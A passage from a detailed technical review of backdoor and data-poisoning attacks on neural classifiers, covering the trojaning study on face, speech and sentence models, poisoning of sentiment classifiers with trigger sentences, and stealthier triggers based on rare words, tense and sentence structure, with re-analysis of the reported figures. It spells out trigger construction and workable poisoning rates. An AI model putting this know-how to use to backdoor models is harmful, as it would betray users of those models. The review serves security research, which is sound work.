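That test is limited evidence against arbitrary triggers because it also replaced retraining with a direct change to the weights. A cleaner test would keep the reconstructed inputs and the retraining, and swap only the computed patch for a logo. Liu and colleagues say that this also "can hardly work". Their comparison of layers includes a version with an arbitrary logo, but they retrain that version from the input layer onwards, so two things change at once. Arbitrary triggers work well when the attacker controls the original training,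 as *BadNets* had shown with its Post-it note. The attacker here has to compute a trigger because they must alter a finished model without its training data.

The attack goes through an internal neuron because targeting the output neuron directly works poorly. In the output-neuron design, the attacker computes a patch that directly raises the target label's probability. With the rest of the picture blank, the patch raised the output to 0.987 out of a possible 1. On real photographs, where the face also affects the output, it produced the target label on only 18.7% of stamped original photographs and 39.7% of stamped photographs of strangers. No layers come after the output, so the attacker has nothing left to retrain. The design is in effect an adversarial attack on an unaltered model, which also explains why clean accuracy stayed at 78.0%.

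Each row reports a single run. The gap between 18.7% and 100% is far too large to be due to chance in which photographs were chosen, but it comes from one patch per design, and other patches might have done better or worse.

### Size, shape and transparency of the trigger

The last row of the table also shows the best result for the face attack, which used a patch covering 10% of the picture. Smaller patches are less conspicuous but reduce clean accuracy more. At 7%, clean accuracy fell to 72.0% and attack success was 98.8%. At 4%, clean accuracy fell to 55.2%, a loss of 22.8 points, and attack success was 71.5%. Liu and colleagues explain that a larger trigger makes stamped pictures easier to tell apart from ordinary ones. A small patch probably also excites the neuron less, so retraining has to change the weights more.

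Making the patch more transparent lowered the attack's success rate from 98.8% for an opaque patch to 86.8% at 30% transparency, 59.2% at 50% and 36.2% at 70%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 72% throughout.

These figures conflict with the headline result for the face model, which is 95.5% attack success and a 2.6-point drop in clean accuracy with a patch described as 70% transparent. A separate comparison of patch shapes lists the same headline figures for a patch shaped like the Apple logo. In that comparison, the results for a square patch match those for 30% transparency, except for a small difference in clean accuracy that may come from rounding or a copying error elsewhere in the study. The headline patch was therefore probably 30% transparent and 70% opaque.

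The trigger's shape also affected how often the attack worked. The logo worked on 95.5% of stamped original photographs and the square on 86.8%, but a watermark spread across the whole picture worked on only 59.1%. Some layers of the network keep only the highest value in each small region, so the effects of a thinly spread trigger are less likely to reach later layers.

### From faces to sounds

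The same search works on a spectrogram. The mask covers a stretch of time, and the trigger is a noise that fills 5%, 10% or 15% of the recording. Liu and colleagues describe it on their slides as an "sss" at the beginning. Their code release contains two such noises, one computed from a late layer of the word recogniser and one from an earlier convolutional layer.

Adding the trigger takes more care than with a photograph, because editing the spectrogram directly could change the spoken word. Liu and colleagues instead convert the spectrogram to sound, mix in the trigger noise, and convert the result back. This process loses some information and adds random noise.

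Unlike an ordinary recording, a stamped one contains the trigger and has also gone through the conversion, so the recogniser could learn to respond partly to traces of the conversion. To rule this out, a tester would convert ordinary recordings to sound and back without adding the trigger, and count how many the backdoored model assigns to the target class. Liu and colleagues do not report this check.

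### From numbers to words

The method is harder to apply to text because the search can change the numbers in a word embedding freely, and almost none of the embeddings it produces will belong to real words. This is a problem for the trigger, which somebody eventually has to type, but not for the reconstructed training inputs, because an attacker can feed those numbers straight into the network.

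The 2017 technical report by Liu and colleagues is the only version of the study with a section on the sentence classifier. The trigger always starts at the 25th word of the input. The longest trigger they print is the five words "trope", "everyday", "mythology", "sparkles" and "ruthless", and a one-word version is "affirming". They say that they chose words without a positive or negative attitude, but "ruthless" seems negative and "affirming" seems positive.

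The network has only one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, so the attack computes the trigger from what the paper calls the last layer. This is probably the layer just before the output, which would leave very few weights to retrain. It can't be the output layer, which has only two neurons, because the paper reports separate results for using two neurons and for using all of them.

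They do not explain how the computed numbers become these words. The closest they come is two equations in the part on smoothing reconstructed inputs. One requires the result y to belong to a set named SEN, and the other minimises the squared difference between VEC(x) and VEC(y). A natural reading is that SEN contains real sentences, VEC turns a sentence into numbers, and the method picks the real sentence whose numbers are closest to the computed ones. But they define neither symbol and do not apply the equations to triggers, and the conference version omits them.

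Even if Liu and colleagues did use the closest word, another might have excited the neuron more. In the two-input example, the search ends near (4.06, −1.88), where the neuron's value is 10. Suppose the vocabulary contains one word at (3, −1) and another at (3.5, −3.5). The first is closer to the computed point but gives the neuron a value of only 7, while the second gives it 10.5. An attacker would do better to run the candidate words through the network and compare the neuron's values. If Liu and colleagues also rejected words with an obvious attitude, the final trigger may excite the neuron much less than the computed numbers did.

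In the released code, the example scripts for computing triggers cover the face model, and Liu and colleagues supply the five-word sentence trigger as a finished file. Other researchers can test that trigger, but they cannot retrace the search that produced it.

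## What the 2018 trojaning study found on spoken digits and on sentences

In the abstract of the trojaning study, Liu and colleagues claim that the backdoors work almost every time without affecting the model's "test accuracy for normal input". But in the introduction they report that this accuracy fell by an average of 2.35 percentage points across four classifiers. The word recogniser and the sentence classifier lost the most, 3 and 3.5 points respectively.

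### Finding the baseline

The main table lists one accuracy for each model and the drop that the backdoor caused. According to the paper's text, the listed accuracy is that of the clean model. If so, the backdoor lowered the word recogniser's accuracy from 96% to 93% and the sentence classifier's from 75.5% to 72.0%.

The paper's other tables contradict this. In the detailed speech results, each accuracy and its drop add up to 99.0% or 99.1%, which must be the clean model's score. The main table's 96% and 3 points also add up to 99%. For sentences, each pair in the detailed results adds up to 79.0%, as do the main table's 75.5% and 3.5 points. The accuracy column therefore gives the backdoored models' accuracy, and the clean models score about 99% on speech and 79% on sentences. The paper's list of abbreviations also defines the measure this way, so the mistake is probably in the sentence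 that describes the column.

It is unclear whether the models were trained on the test items. Liu and colleagues report the results as "test accuracy" in their tables, but they label the speech recordings in their code release "original training dataset", and a footnote in the paper mentions using training data to check that a backdoored model still performs its original task. If the speech recogniser was trained on these recordings, its 99% accuracy may partly reflect memorisation, and the drop in accuracy on new recordings could be larger or smaller than reported.

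This is less of a worry for the sentences, because the attacked classifier's clean score of 79% looks much more like a score on held-out data than on training data. The classifier is built on public code called *CNN sentence*, whose sample output shows about 92% accuracy on training sentences after three passes through the data and about 81% on held-out ones.

### Spoken digits

The recogniser came from a public project named *Speech Recognition with the caffe deep learning framework*, which advertises 99% accuracy on spoken numbers. The project had reached only the first of its three milestones. Its to-do list included adding categories for silence, common noises such as typing, and all other noises. Without these categories, the recogniser must classify every sound, even a burst of noise, as one of the ten digits.

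The project's sample spectrogram shows "Karen" saying "zero" at 160 words per minute, which sounds like a setting in a text-to-speech program. If much of the data is synthetic, the recordings probably vary less than recordings of real speakers. That would make the digits and the trigger easier to learn.

Liu and colleagues varied how much of the recording the trigger noise fills:

| Noise, as a share of the recording | Clean accuracy | Drop in points | Attack success, original recordings | Attack success, external recordings |
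|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.0% | 7.0 | 82.8% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 96.8% | 2.3 | 96.3% | 100% |
| 15% | 97.5% | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |

The longest noise gave the best result on both measures. The clean model makes errors on about 1% of recordings, while the backdoored versions make errors on 2.5% with the longest noise, 3.2% with the middle one and 8% with the shortest. Liu and colleagues describe the recogniser's performance with the longest noise as almost equal to the original's, but that version makes about two and a half times as many errors.

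If someone dictates a ten-digit phone number and the recogniser's errors on the digits are independent, the clean model gets the whole number right about 90% of the time. With the backdoor, this falls to 78% for the longest noise and 43% for the shortest. A customer who knew that the original model scored 99% on single digits would probably notice the drop to 43% and might well notice the drop to 78%.

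The face model's accuracy fell by 2.6 points, nearly the same as the recogniser's 3 points. But the face model was already wrong on 22% of photographs before the attack, so its errors rose by only about 12%, while the recogniser's roughly quadrupled. Liu and colleagues write that most of the lost accuracy comes from borderline cases, but they don't report how many there were. They also don't report accuracy for each digit, so the extra errors could be spread evenly or fall mostly on one or two digits.

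Making the noise less noticeable lowers clean accuracy and makes the trigger less reliable. The paper claims that people can hardly distinguish a stamped recording from the original, but it reports no listening test and does not specify which noise length the claim applies to. A noise that fills 15% of a recording of one short word may be fairly easy to hear.

The study also gives two different results for the 10% noise. In the main table, clean accuracy is 96%, the drop is 3 points and the attack succeeds on every stamped recording. In the detailed results, clean accuracy is 96.8%, the drop is 2.3 points and the attack succeeds on 96.3% of stamped recordings. Rounding doesn't explain the differences, but the tables may describe two different attacks, because the code release includes triggers computed from two different layers. The safest reading is that the 10% noise works on between 96%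 and 100% of stamped recordings.

### What the speech success rates include

Liu and colleagues do not say whether they excluded inputs already in the target class when they measured attack success. In their published sound examples, the target is "zero" and the stamped recordings are of "one" to "nine", but the results in their tables may include all ten digits.

The base-rate correction makes little difference for speech. If the ten digits are equally common and the clean model would give the target label to a tenth of the stamped recordings, the correction lowers the attack's success rate from 82.8% to 80.9% with 5% noise and from 96.3% to 95.9% with 10% noise.

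The correction would matter more if the noise pushed the clean model towards the target. It might, because the attacker computes the noise to excite a neuron already connected to the ten outputs, and the recogniser has no category for noise. Liu and colleagues do not report how the clean model labels the stamped recordings, but they released the original model and the stamped data, so anyone could check.

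The results on external recordings are harder to interpret. These recordings come from LibriSpeech, a collection of speech from audiobooks. Audiobook readers seldom say a single digit, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how they cut the audio into clips or whether the clips contain digits. They also report no clean accuracy on this audio. If a clip contains no digit, the trigger has no correct answer to override, so a success rate of 100% only means that the trigger reliably produces the target label. The face backdoor also worked more often on people the model had not been trained to recognize than on those it had. An attacker who adds the trigger to real spoken digits should expect results closer to those on the original recordings.

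### Sentences

The sentence classifier works on single sentences from film reviews, and the backdoor is meant to make it label any sentence with the trigger words added as positive. In the 2017 technical report, Liu and colleagues used triggers of one, three, five and ten words. The three-word trigger was "boris", "approach" and "hal".

| Trigger length | Clean accuracy | Drop in points | Attack success, original sentences | Attack success, external sentences |
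|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 75.0% | 4.0 | 75.3% | 64.0% |
| 3 words | 75.8% | 3.2 | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| 5 words | 75.5% | 3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| 10 words | 75.4% | 3.6 | 90.9% | 88.6% |

The classifier's error rate rose from 21% to between 24.2% and 25%, a relative increase of 15% to 19%. A user would be less likely to notice this than the change in the word recogniser, because the clean classifier already misclassified about one sentence in five.

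The drop is similar in every version, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one retraining run. But every version is compared with the same clean model, whose score could be unusually high or low. In the sample output of *CNN sentence*, accuracy on held-out sentences is 79.3% after the first pass through the training data, 76.8% after the second and 81.0% after the third. Accuracy may settle down after these early passes, but stopping the training of a clean classifier one pass earlier or later could still change its accuracy by as much as the backdoor did. Liu and colleagues also do not give the number of test sentences, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval from the paper.

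Base rates matter much more here than for the digits, because there are only two labels. Take the three-word trigger, with its reported success rate of 76.6%. Suppose that the test set has equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, that Liu and colleagues stamped all of them, and that the clean model would label half of the stamped sentences positive. The correction then gives

(76.6% − 50%) / (100% − 50%) = 53%

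So the trigger would flip only about half of the sentences that the clean model would have labelled negative. If Liu and colleagues instead added the trigger only to negative sentences, the clean model would mislabel perhaps 21% of them as positive, and the corrected rate would be 70%. Both calculations assume that the three trigger words don't affect the clean model and that, without them, the backdoored model would make the same mistakes as the clean one.

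The same two calculations give 82% and 88% for the five-word trigger. It works well under either assumption, but the one-word and three-word triggers may fail on almost half of the sentences an attacker cares about.

Comparison with a clean model matters most for the one-word trigger, "affirming". A sentiment classifier may well score the word as positive even without a backdoor, in which case some of the 75.3% would come from ordinary sentiment analysis. Liu and colleagues do not report how the clean model labels stamped sentences.

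### Trigger length and position

Liu and colleagues say that a longer trigger works better because it carries more weight in the sentence. That doesn't explain why success jumped by 14 points between three words and five, then stayed flat up to ten.

The classifier's design may explain this. WildML's *Implementing a CNN for Text Classification in TensorFlow* describes a version of the same type of network in which each filter covers three, four or five neighbouring words, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response. If the attacked classifier has filters of the same widths, a five-word trigger can fill even the widest filter, while a three-word trigger can fill only the narrowest. Words beyond the fifth would then add little. This is a guess based on four triggers made of different words, and the particular words may matter more than their number.

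The paper gives the size of the five-word trigger as 7.8% of the input, which is 5 divided by 64. This makes the trigger look smaller than it is, because most sentences have fewer than 64 words and the program fills the remaining places with blanks. In WildML's version, the longest sentence has 59 words. Five words added to a 20-word sentence make up a fifth of the text a person would read. The words also have no grammatical connection to the sentence or to each other, so a human reader would find them odd.

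Because the trigger always starts at the 25th place, a 20-word sentence is followed by four blanks that someone typing a review could not reproduce. This probably doesn't matter much, because a network that keeps only each filter's strongest response largely ignores where in the text it occurred. Longer sentences are a bigger problem, because the trigger must either push later words along or replace them, and Liu and colleagues do not say which. Replacing them could remove the negative words from a sentence and make the positive label more likely even without a backdoor.

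It is also unclear which external sentences they used. The paper cites a set of questions that other researchers had sorted by the type of answer expected. A question such as "Who wrote this book?" is neither positive nor negative, so the set has no sentiment labels and a clean classifier might split it in any proportion. The code release instead names Cornell's film-review data, which the paper lists as the source of the original sentences. The external sentences may overlap with the original ones if the release is right. If the paper is right, the 65.6% for the three-word trigger cannot be corrected without knowing how the clean model labels the questions.

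### The number of neurons

For the face model, computing the trigger from more neurons weakened the attack. The results for speech and sentences differ from each other:

| Neurons used | Speech: clean accuracy | Speech: attack success | Sentences: clean accuracy | Sentences: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97.0% | 100% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Two | 97.0% | 100% | 75.7% | 71.7% |
| All in the layer | 96.8% | 100% | 75.1% | 61.5% |

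Liu and colleagues attribute the steady speech results to the recogniser being much smaller than the face model and having neurons that are mostly easy to excite. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the sentence classifier is even smaller, with about 19,500 neurons to the recogniser's five million, and its attack success fell by 15 points when they used the whole layer.

A more likely cause is that a text trigger has to consist of real words. A noise can take almost any value at each point in the spectrogram, so one noise may excite many neurons together. With three words, the attacker has far fewer choices, and words that excite one neuron may have little effect on the others.

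The one-neuron figures for sentences exactly match the three-word results, so the comparison probably used the three-word trigger throughout. With the whole layer, the reported 61.5% is not much above the 50% that a clean model might produce if Liu and colleagues stamped every sentence. The rate on the external sentences was only 36.0%, and without the clean model's rate on them, it is impossible to tell whether the trigger had any effect.

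### Time on a laptop

The attacks needed very little equipment. The slides for Liu's (2018) conference talk list a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor.

| Stage | Word recogniser | Sentence classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the trigger | 2.9 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Reconstructing training inputs | 400 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Retraining | 21 minutes | 4 minutes |

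Reconstructing the inputs takes more than nine-tenths of the total time, but the inputs depend on the model and not on the trigger, so an attacker should be able to reuse them. A second trigger would then take about 24 minutes for the same recogniser and less than five for the sentence classifier. An attacker could try dozens of triggers and keep the one that reduced clean accuracy least. The times in the table are for the layer that worked best and exclude time spent trying other layers. Retraining takes longer when the chosen layer is closer to the input.

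### The models that scored higher than the originals

The abstract also mentions backdoored models that were more accurate than the originals on public data. Liu and colleagues produced these models by adding the public data set to the retraining data, then measured their accuracy on that same data set.

| | Word recogniser | Sentence classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.0% | 79.3% |
| Change from the original model | 0 points | +0.3 points |
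| Attack success, original data | 96.8% | 80.1% |
| Attack success, external data | 100% | 74.0% |

According to the 2018 study, all four classifiers treated this way outperform the originals, but the word recogniser only equals its original. The sentence classifier gains 0.3 points, which is very little for a model trained on the test sentences and their correct labels.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models are overfitted, meaning that they fit the particular examples used in training, and that the higher scores do not necessarily make the models better on new inputs. They argue that a user who compares two downloads on one public data set may pick the one with the higher score, and that an attacker can arrange for that to be the backdoored one.

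That is a realistic danger, but it is different from the claim that the attack leaves accuracy intact. Liu and colleagues do not report how the original model scores after the same further training without the trigger. Unlike the main attack, this version also requires the attacker to have labelled public data.

Raising the score also made the sentence backdoor less reliable. Its success rate fell from 90.8% to 80.1% on the original sentences and from 88.6% to 74.0% on the external ones. If Liu and colleagues stamped equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, the corrected rate on the original sentences falls from 82% to 60%. The extra training examples presumably pull the classifier back towards the correct labels, even on sentences that contain the trigger. An attacker could therefore match the original classifier's score or have a trigger that works nine times in ten, but Liu and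 colleagues do not report a version that does both.

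## Poisoning the training data of a sentiment classifier

An attacker who can add reviews to the training data can choose a trigger rather than compute one. Dai and Chen choose an ordinary sentence, and the user's training connects it to the target class. The sentence triggers in the trojaning study were strings of unrelated words because they had to activate a neuron in a network that was already trained.

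They have in mind outsourced training jobs and insiders who tamper with a trusted data source.

### Why the trigger goes in at random places

The attacker inserts a trigger sentence, unrelated to the film's quality, into copies of some negative reviews and labels the copies positive. Dai and Chen define the poisoned training set to include the original reviews, still labeled negative. The network therefore trains on two versions of each copied review that have opposite labels and differ only in the trigger sentence. It can fit both labels only if that sentence outweighs everything negative in the review.

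The attacker inserts the sentence at a random point in each training copy, even in the middle of another sentence. One example reads "but I watched this 3D movie last weekend I'll stick to Jackie Chan movies". To use the backdoor later, the attacker puts the sentence between two others, where it reads naturally.

Placing the trigger sentence at random should make the classifier react to it wherever it appears. An LSTM computes its gates from the current word and its previous output. If the trigger always opened the review, that previous output would be the same each time the trigger began, and the network could learn to respond to the trigger only in that state. With random placement, different words come before the trigger in every review, so the trigger is all that the poisoned reviews reliably share. The number of words after the trigger also varies, so the network has to learn to retain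 information about it over both short and long stretches.

Dai and Chen do not train a version with the trigger in a fixed position, so they do not show how much random placement helps. In *BadNL*, which compares several kinds of text trigger, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence that position matters. They attacked an LSTM by altering one character in one word of a film review. The attack succeeded on 100% of reviews containing the trigger when that word came last, 89.5% when it came first and 71.8% when it was in the middle. The last word is the one the network processes most recently. When they altered three characters, the gap almost disappeared.

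The random placement breaks some sentences in half, which anyone who read the poisoned training reviews would notice. Inserting the trigger only between sentences would avoid this and still vary its position.

### Trigger length and number of poisoned reviews

Dai and Chen took 20,000 reviews of fewer than 500 words from IMDB, a film website, and used half for training and half for testing. Each half had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. They tested three triggers, of 5, 10 and 15 words. The shortest was "I watched this 3D movie". The 10-word trigger added "with my friends last Friday" to the end of it, and the 15-word trigger also included the phrase "at the best cinema nearby".

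For each trigger they poisoned between 50 and 500 negative reviews, which gives poisoning rates of 0.5% to 5% by their formula. They trained five models per setting and report the averages:

| Poisoned reviews | Success, 5 words | Success, 10 words | Success, 15 words | Clean accuracy, 5 words | Clean accuracy, 10 words | Clean accuracy, 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.52% | 72.59% | 78.44% | 83.99% | 83.60% | 83.95% |
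| 100 | 81.96% | 90.29% | 95.47% | 84.35% | 84.01% | 84.37% |
| 200 | 96.76% | 98.15% | 98.32% | 84.18% | 84.04% | 84.25% |
| 300 | 99.27% | 99.07% | 99.73% | 83.72% | 84.17% | 83.92% |
| 400 | 99.53% | 99.53% | 99.73% | 83.49% | 83.95% | 84.43% |
| 500 | 98.60% | 99.73% | 99.40% | 84.09% | 84.29% | 84.19% |

The clean model scores 84.50%. In the abstract, Dai and Chen claim a success rate of around 95% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but that is the result for the longest trigger. The five-word trigger reaches 82% at the same rate and needs twice as many poisoned reviews to pass 95%.

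The network needs fewer examples to learn a longer trigger sentence, perhaps because it has more words to recognise the trigger by. However, there is only one sentence of each length, so the choice of words could also explain part of the difference.

### How far the figures support the claim

The largest of the 18 drops in clean accuracy is 1.01 points, for the five-word trigger with 400 poisoned reviews. Chance could account for much of this drop, because it is the largest of 18 and each accuracy, measured on 10,000 test reviews, has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

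All 18 settings score below the clean model, though, by 0.4 points on average. Either poisoning lowers accuracy slightly, or the clean model happened to score well, which would affect every comparison because they all use the same baseline. The second explanation looks more likely, because the drop does not grow with the number of poisoned reviews. Accuracy averages 83.8% across the three triggers with 50 poisoned reviews and 84.2% with 500. Dai and Chen do not say whether the baseline is also an average over five runs. Poisoning probably lowers accuracy by between zero and one point, which supports their claim better than most of the early evidence does.

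They do not report accuracy for each class. Every poisoned example trains the network to label a negative text positive, so any extra errors may be mainly on negative reviews. In that case, a one-point drop overall would be a two-point drop on negative reviews.

The success rates for each trigger come from 300 test reviews with that trigger inserted. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the standard error is about 2.2 points for the five-word trigger and 1.2 for the 15-word one, so the 13.5-point gap between them is real. With 300 or more poisoned reviews, the triggers differ by at most about one point, or three of the 300 test reviews. The averages also don't show the spread between runs, which matters most at low poisoning rates.

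The study includes no test of the clean model on the stamped reviews. A classifier that is right 84.5% of the time already labels 15.5% of negative reviews positive if its errors are evenly split between the classes. With 100 poisoned reviews, the base-rate correction then changes the success rates from 82%, 90% and 95% to 79%, 89% and 95%. With 50 poisoned reviews, it lowers the five-word trigger's success rate from 58% to 50%.

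This assumes that the trigger sentence does not affect the clean model. The 15-word trigger contains the word "best", which might lead even a model without a backdoor to label a few more reviews positive. A later experiment suggests that such sentences have little effect. Yang and colleagues inserted a similar sentence, without "best", into negative IMDB reviews, and their clean model labelled 6.2% of them positive, which is about its ordinary error rate. Their model was BERT, a larger network that Google trained on general text and that others fine-tune for particular tasks.

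So the main result still holds after the correction. One hundred relabelled reviews in a training set of about 10,000 are enough to create a backdoor that usually works.

### Rare words and words that fit the context

When the trigger is a fixed sentence, every poisoned review contains the same words. In *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, Chen and Dai (2020) search for such words to find the poisoned examples. Much of the work over the next two years went into triggers that are harder to spot.

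A single-word trigger is shorter than a sentence, but the attacker must choose how common the word should be. A meaningless token such as "cf" or "bb" almost never occurs in ordinary reviews, so the classifier learns it easily, but it looks odd to a reader. A common word looks natural, but it also appears in correctly labeled training reviews, which weakens its link to the target class. It may also activate the backdoor in reviews the attacker hasn't altered. Chen and colleagues found that rarer words worked slightly better.

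They also tried to make the trigger word fit its surroundings. The attacker secretly chooses a fixed word, such as "first", and hides one position in the review. A language model predicts which word would fit there. The attacker then mixes the embeddings of the two words:

mixed embedding = λ × fitting word + (1 − λ) × secret word

The trigger is a real word close to this mixture. The attacker skips the two nearest words, usually the fitting word and the secret word themselves, and any word whose part of speech differs from the fitting word's. In one example, "many of its ideas" becomes "many of its notions". The trigger word changes from review to review, but these words all lie in the direction of "first", and the classifier can learn that direction. On single review sentences, the attack worked over 95% of the time with the trigger at the beginning or end of a text, even when the secret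 word was "film", which occurs 1,162 times in the data.

With λ at 0.5, the attack succeeded on about 96% of stamped IMDB reviews, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.5 points, depending on the trigger's position. With λ at 1, the trigger is simply a word that fits, and success fell to 50.3%, which probably means there was no backdoor at all. Some of the stamped examples that Chen and colleagues print already belonged to the target class. If they stamped positive and negative IMDB reviews alike, a clean model would score about 50%, and the corrected success rate for λ at 0.5 would be about 92%.

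Another of their designs replaces a word with its rarest near-synonym. It takes the synonyms from the nearest embeddings, but words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences. One example turns "Offers a breath of the fresh air" into "Denies a breath of the fresh air". This design's success rates of 90% to 97% are weak evidence of a backdoor without a clean model's results on the same texts, because some replacements change what the review means.

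Chen and colleagues also used grammar as a trigger. They changed verbs to the future perfect continuous, so that "Manages to be original" became "Will have been managing to be original". The attack worked on at least 97% of texts with this trigger in all three of their data sets and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. When they used the present perfect on IMDB, where 44% of reviews contain it, both success and clean accuracy were about ten points lower. On a data set where only 5.3% of texts contain that tense, success fell by half a point. Clean accuracy falls when the trigger is common because ordinary reviews then set off the backdoor.

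Most of these results depend on far more poisoned data than Dai and Chen used. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues add a copy of every training text with the trigger inserted, so half of the final training set is poisoned. Using BERT, they searched for the lowest workable poisoning rate on just one of their sentiment data sets, which contains single review sentences with five labels. On that data set, fixed words and sentences needed a rate of 2% to work every time, and the context-aware words needed 6% to work 90% of the time. These rates are percentages of the original training set, as are Dai and Chen's.

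### Sentence structure

The tense trigger still produces sentences that nobody would write. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) use sentence structure as the trigger, paraphrasing the whole sentence so that no particular word has to appear. For example, they turn "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".

Qi and colleagues first parse the training sentences to find out how common each structure is. They choose the rarest of the 20 structures that their paraphrasing program handles well, a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause. It accounts for only 0.01% of the film-review sentences. The program rewrites some of the training sentences in this form, and they discard paraphrases that repeat words or to which a language model assigns a very low probability. They give the remaining paraphrases the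 target label.

A rare sentence structure works better as a trigger than a common one, for the same reason that rare words and tenses do. When Qi and colleagues instead used the most common structure, which 32% of the sentences already had, the attack's success rate on BERT fell from 96.9% to 88.9% and clean accuracy fell from 90.4% to 86.6%.

Using single sentences from film reviews, they compared their trigger with rare words and with a fixed sentence in Dai and Chen's style, "I watched this movie". The last column gives a score out of 100 for how well people could pick out the sentences with a trigger.

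| Trigger | Bidirectional LSTM: clean accuracy | Bidirectional LSTM: success | BERT: clean accuracy | BERT: success | Detection by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 78.97% | – | 92.20% | – | – |
| Rare word | 76.88% | 94.05% | 90.88% | 100% | 72.5 |
| Fixed sentence | 78.63% | 98.79% | 90.82% | 100% | 86.8 |
| Sentence structure | 76.66% | 93.08% | 90.93% | 98.18% | 9.9 |

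The fixed sentence works best on the LSTM and reduces accuracy least there, which independently supports Dai and Chen's result, although at a much higher poisoning rate. Qi and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training set for these results. They chose the rate on separate validation data to make success as high as possible while keeping the loss of clean accuracy below two points. The losses in the table are therefore small partly because the rate was chosen to limit them. On the test data, the structure trigger exceeded that limit on the LSTM, with a loss of 2.3 points.

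The structure trigger is less reliable on the LSTM than on BERT. Qi and colleagues suspected that the LSTM was worse at recognising structure. To test this, they trained a small classifier on top of each backdoored model to tell paraphrased sentences from originals. The classifier was right 78.4% of the time on the LSTM and 96.6% on BERT. They suggest that more powerful models may be easier to backdoor because they learn more kinds of features, although two models are not much evidence for a trend.

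To test whether people could spot the stamped sentences, the researchers mixed 40 of them with 160 ordinary ones and took the majority vote of three annotators. The score is high only if the annotators find most of the stamped sentences and rarely flag ordinary ones. Flagging a fifth of the sentences at random would score about 20. The annotators scored 9.9, so they could hardly tell which sentences were stamped. But they judged the sentences one at a time. Counting sentence structures across the poisoned training set would reveal the stamped structure, which should occur once in 10,000 sentences but makes up about a fifth of the data.

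Qi and colleagues do not report how a clean model labels the paraphrased sentences, but Shen and colleagues do. Their results matter for judging the attack on film reviews, because a clean LSTM already gave the target label to 47.6% of the paraphrased sentences and a clean BERT to 25.5%. The clean BERT gave that label to 8.9% of sentences with rare words. One likely reason for the difference is that some paraphrases are garbled, such as one that ends "it was for a slummy Hollywood caper flick".

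After correction, the structure trigger's success rate falls from 93% to 87% on the LSTM and from 98.2% to 97.6% on BERT. The backdoor is still strong, but the LSTM would have misclassified almost half of the stamped sentences without it. The corrected rates are approximate, because Shen and colleagues probably copied their film-review figures for the backdoored models from *Hidden Killer*. The two sets of figures match to the second decimal. If they were copied, the clean and backdoored rates may come from different sets of paraphrases. On the two other data sets that Shen and colleagues tested with this trigger, offensive posts and news topics, clean models gave the target label to only 4% to 6% of stamped texts, so the problem seems specific to sentiment.

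### Fragments that also activate the backdoor

Yang and colleagues tested whether part of a long trigger sentence is enough to activate a backdoor. If the whole sentence is required, accidental activation seems unlikely, since hardly anybody would write exactly those 14 or 15 words. They poisoned 10% of the negative IMDB reviews, trained BERT on the result, and then inserted either the whole trigger or a shorter sentence made from its words into negative test reviews.

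| Inserted sentence | Clean model: labelled positive | Backdoored model: labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend" (whole trigger) | 6.2% | 96.0% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.9% | 94.4% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.7% | 92.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.8% | 39.6% |

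People do write sentences like the first two fragments in film reviews. Clean accuracy was 93.41% with the backdoor and 93.46% without it.

Part of the trigger sentence can activate the backdoor because the poisoned reviews always contain the complete sentence, and hardly any other review contains a long piece of it. A model that responds to half the sentence therefore fits the training data as well as one that requires all of it. Yang and colleagues also examined the attention weights in BERT's last layer, which set how much each word contributes to the final decision. When the full trigger was present, almost all the weight fell on its words, and a fragment still received a large share.

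The false triggered rate, averaged over five fragments, was 64% on IMDB and 55% and 72% on two sets of product and business reviews. It was 88% and 99% on two sets of online comments, where the task was to detect abuse.

Dai and Chen do not run this test. Their three triggers all begin with "I watched this 3D movie", so a model trained on the 15-word version may well react to the first five words alone. Their LSTM could behave differently from the BERT model that Yang and colleagues tested with a slightly different sentence, but the training data has the same gap.

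Rare words are unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident, but a program can find them easily. Yang and colleagues deleted each word in turn and checked whether the text became more predictable to a language model. This exposed the rare word in 99.96% of the IMDB reviews that contained one, but exposed the trigger sentence in only 0.04%. The annotators in *Hidden Killer*, however, found the inserted sentence more easily than the rare word. They read single sentences of about 19 words, where an extra statement stands out more than in a long review.

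Yang and colleagues then designed a backdoor that only the complete trigger should activate. The attacker chooses three ordinary words, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and trains the model on two kinds of extra examples. Reviews containing all three words receive the target label, while reviews containing only two keep their correct labels, so that the model learns that two are not enough. The two-word reviews have to include both positive and negative ones. If they were all negative, the model could learn to label any review containing two of the words as negative, which would be another backdoor.

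During this step, the attacker changes only the embeddings of the three trigger words. On IMDB, the average false triggered rate fell from 64% to 8%, close to the clean model's ordinary error rate, while attack success stayed at 95.7%. The attacker can also vary the sentence, since three other sentences containing the same words worked just as often.

This method requires more of the attacker than Dai and Chen's, in which the attacker never touches the model. It also doesn't prevent one kind of false trigger, because a genuine negative review that mentions friends, a cinema and a weekend would probably still activate the backdoor. Adding words to the trigger makes such accidents rarer. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, which concerns language models that use tools, one-word triggers fired on about 1% of ordinary requests and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%.

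### Later trigger designs

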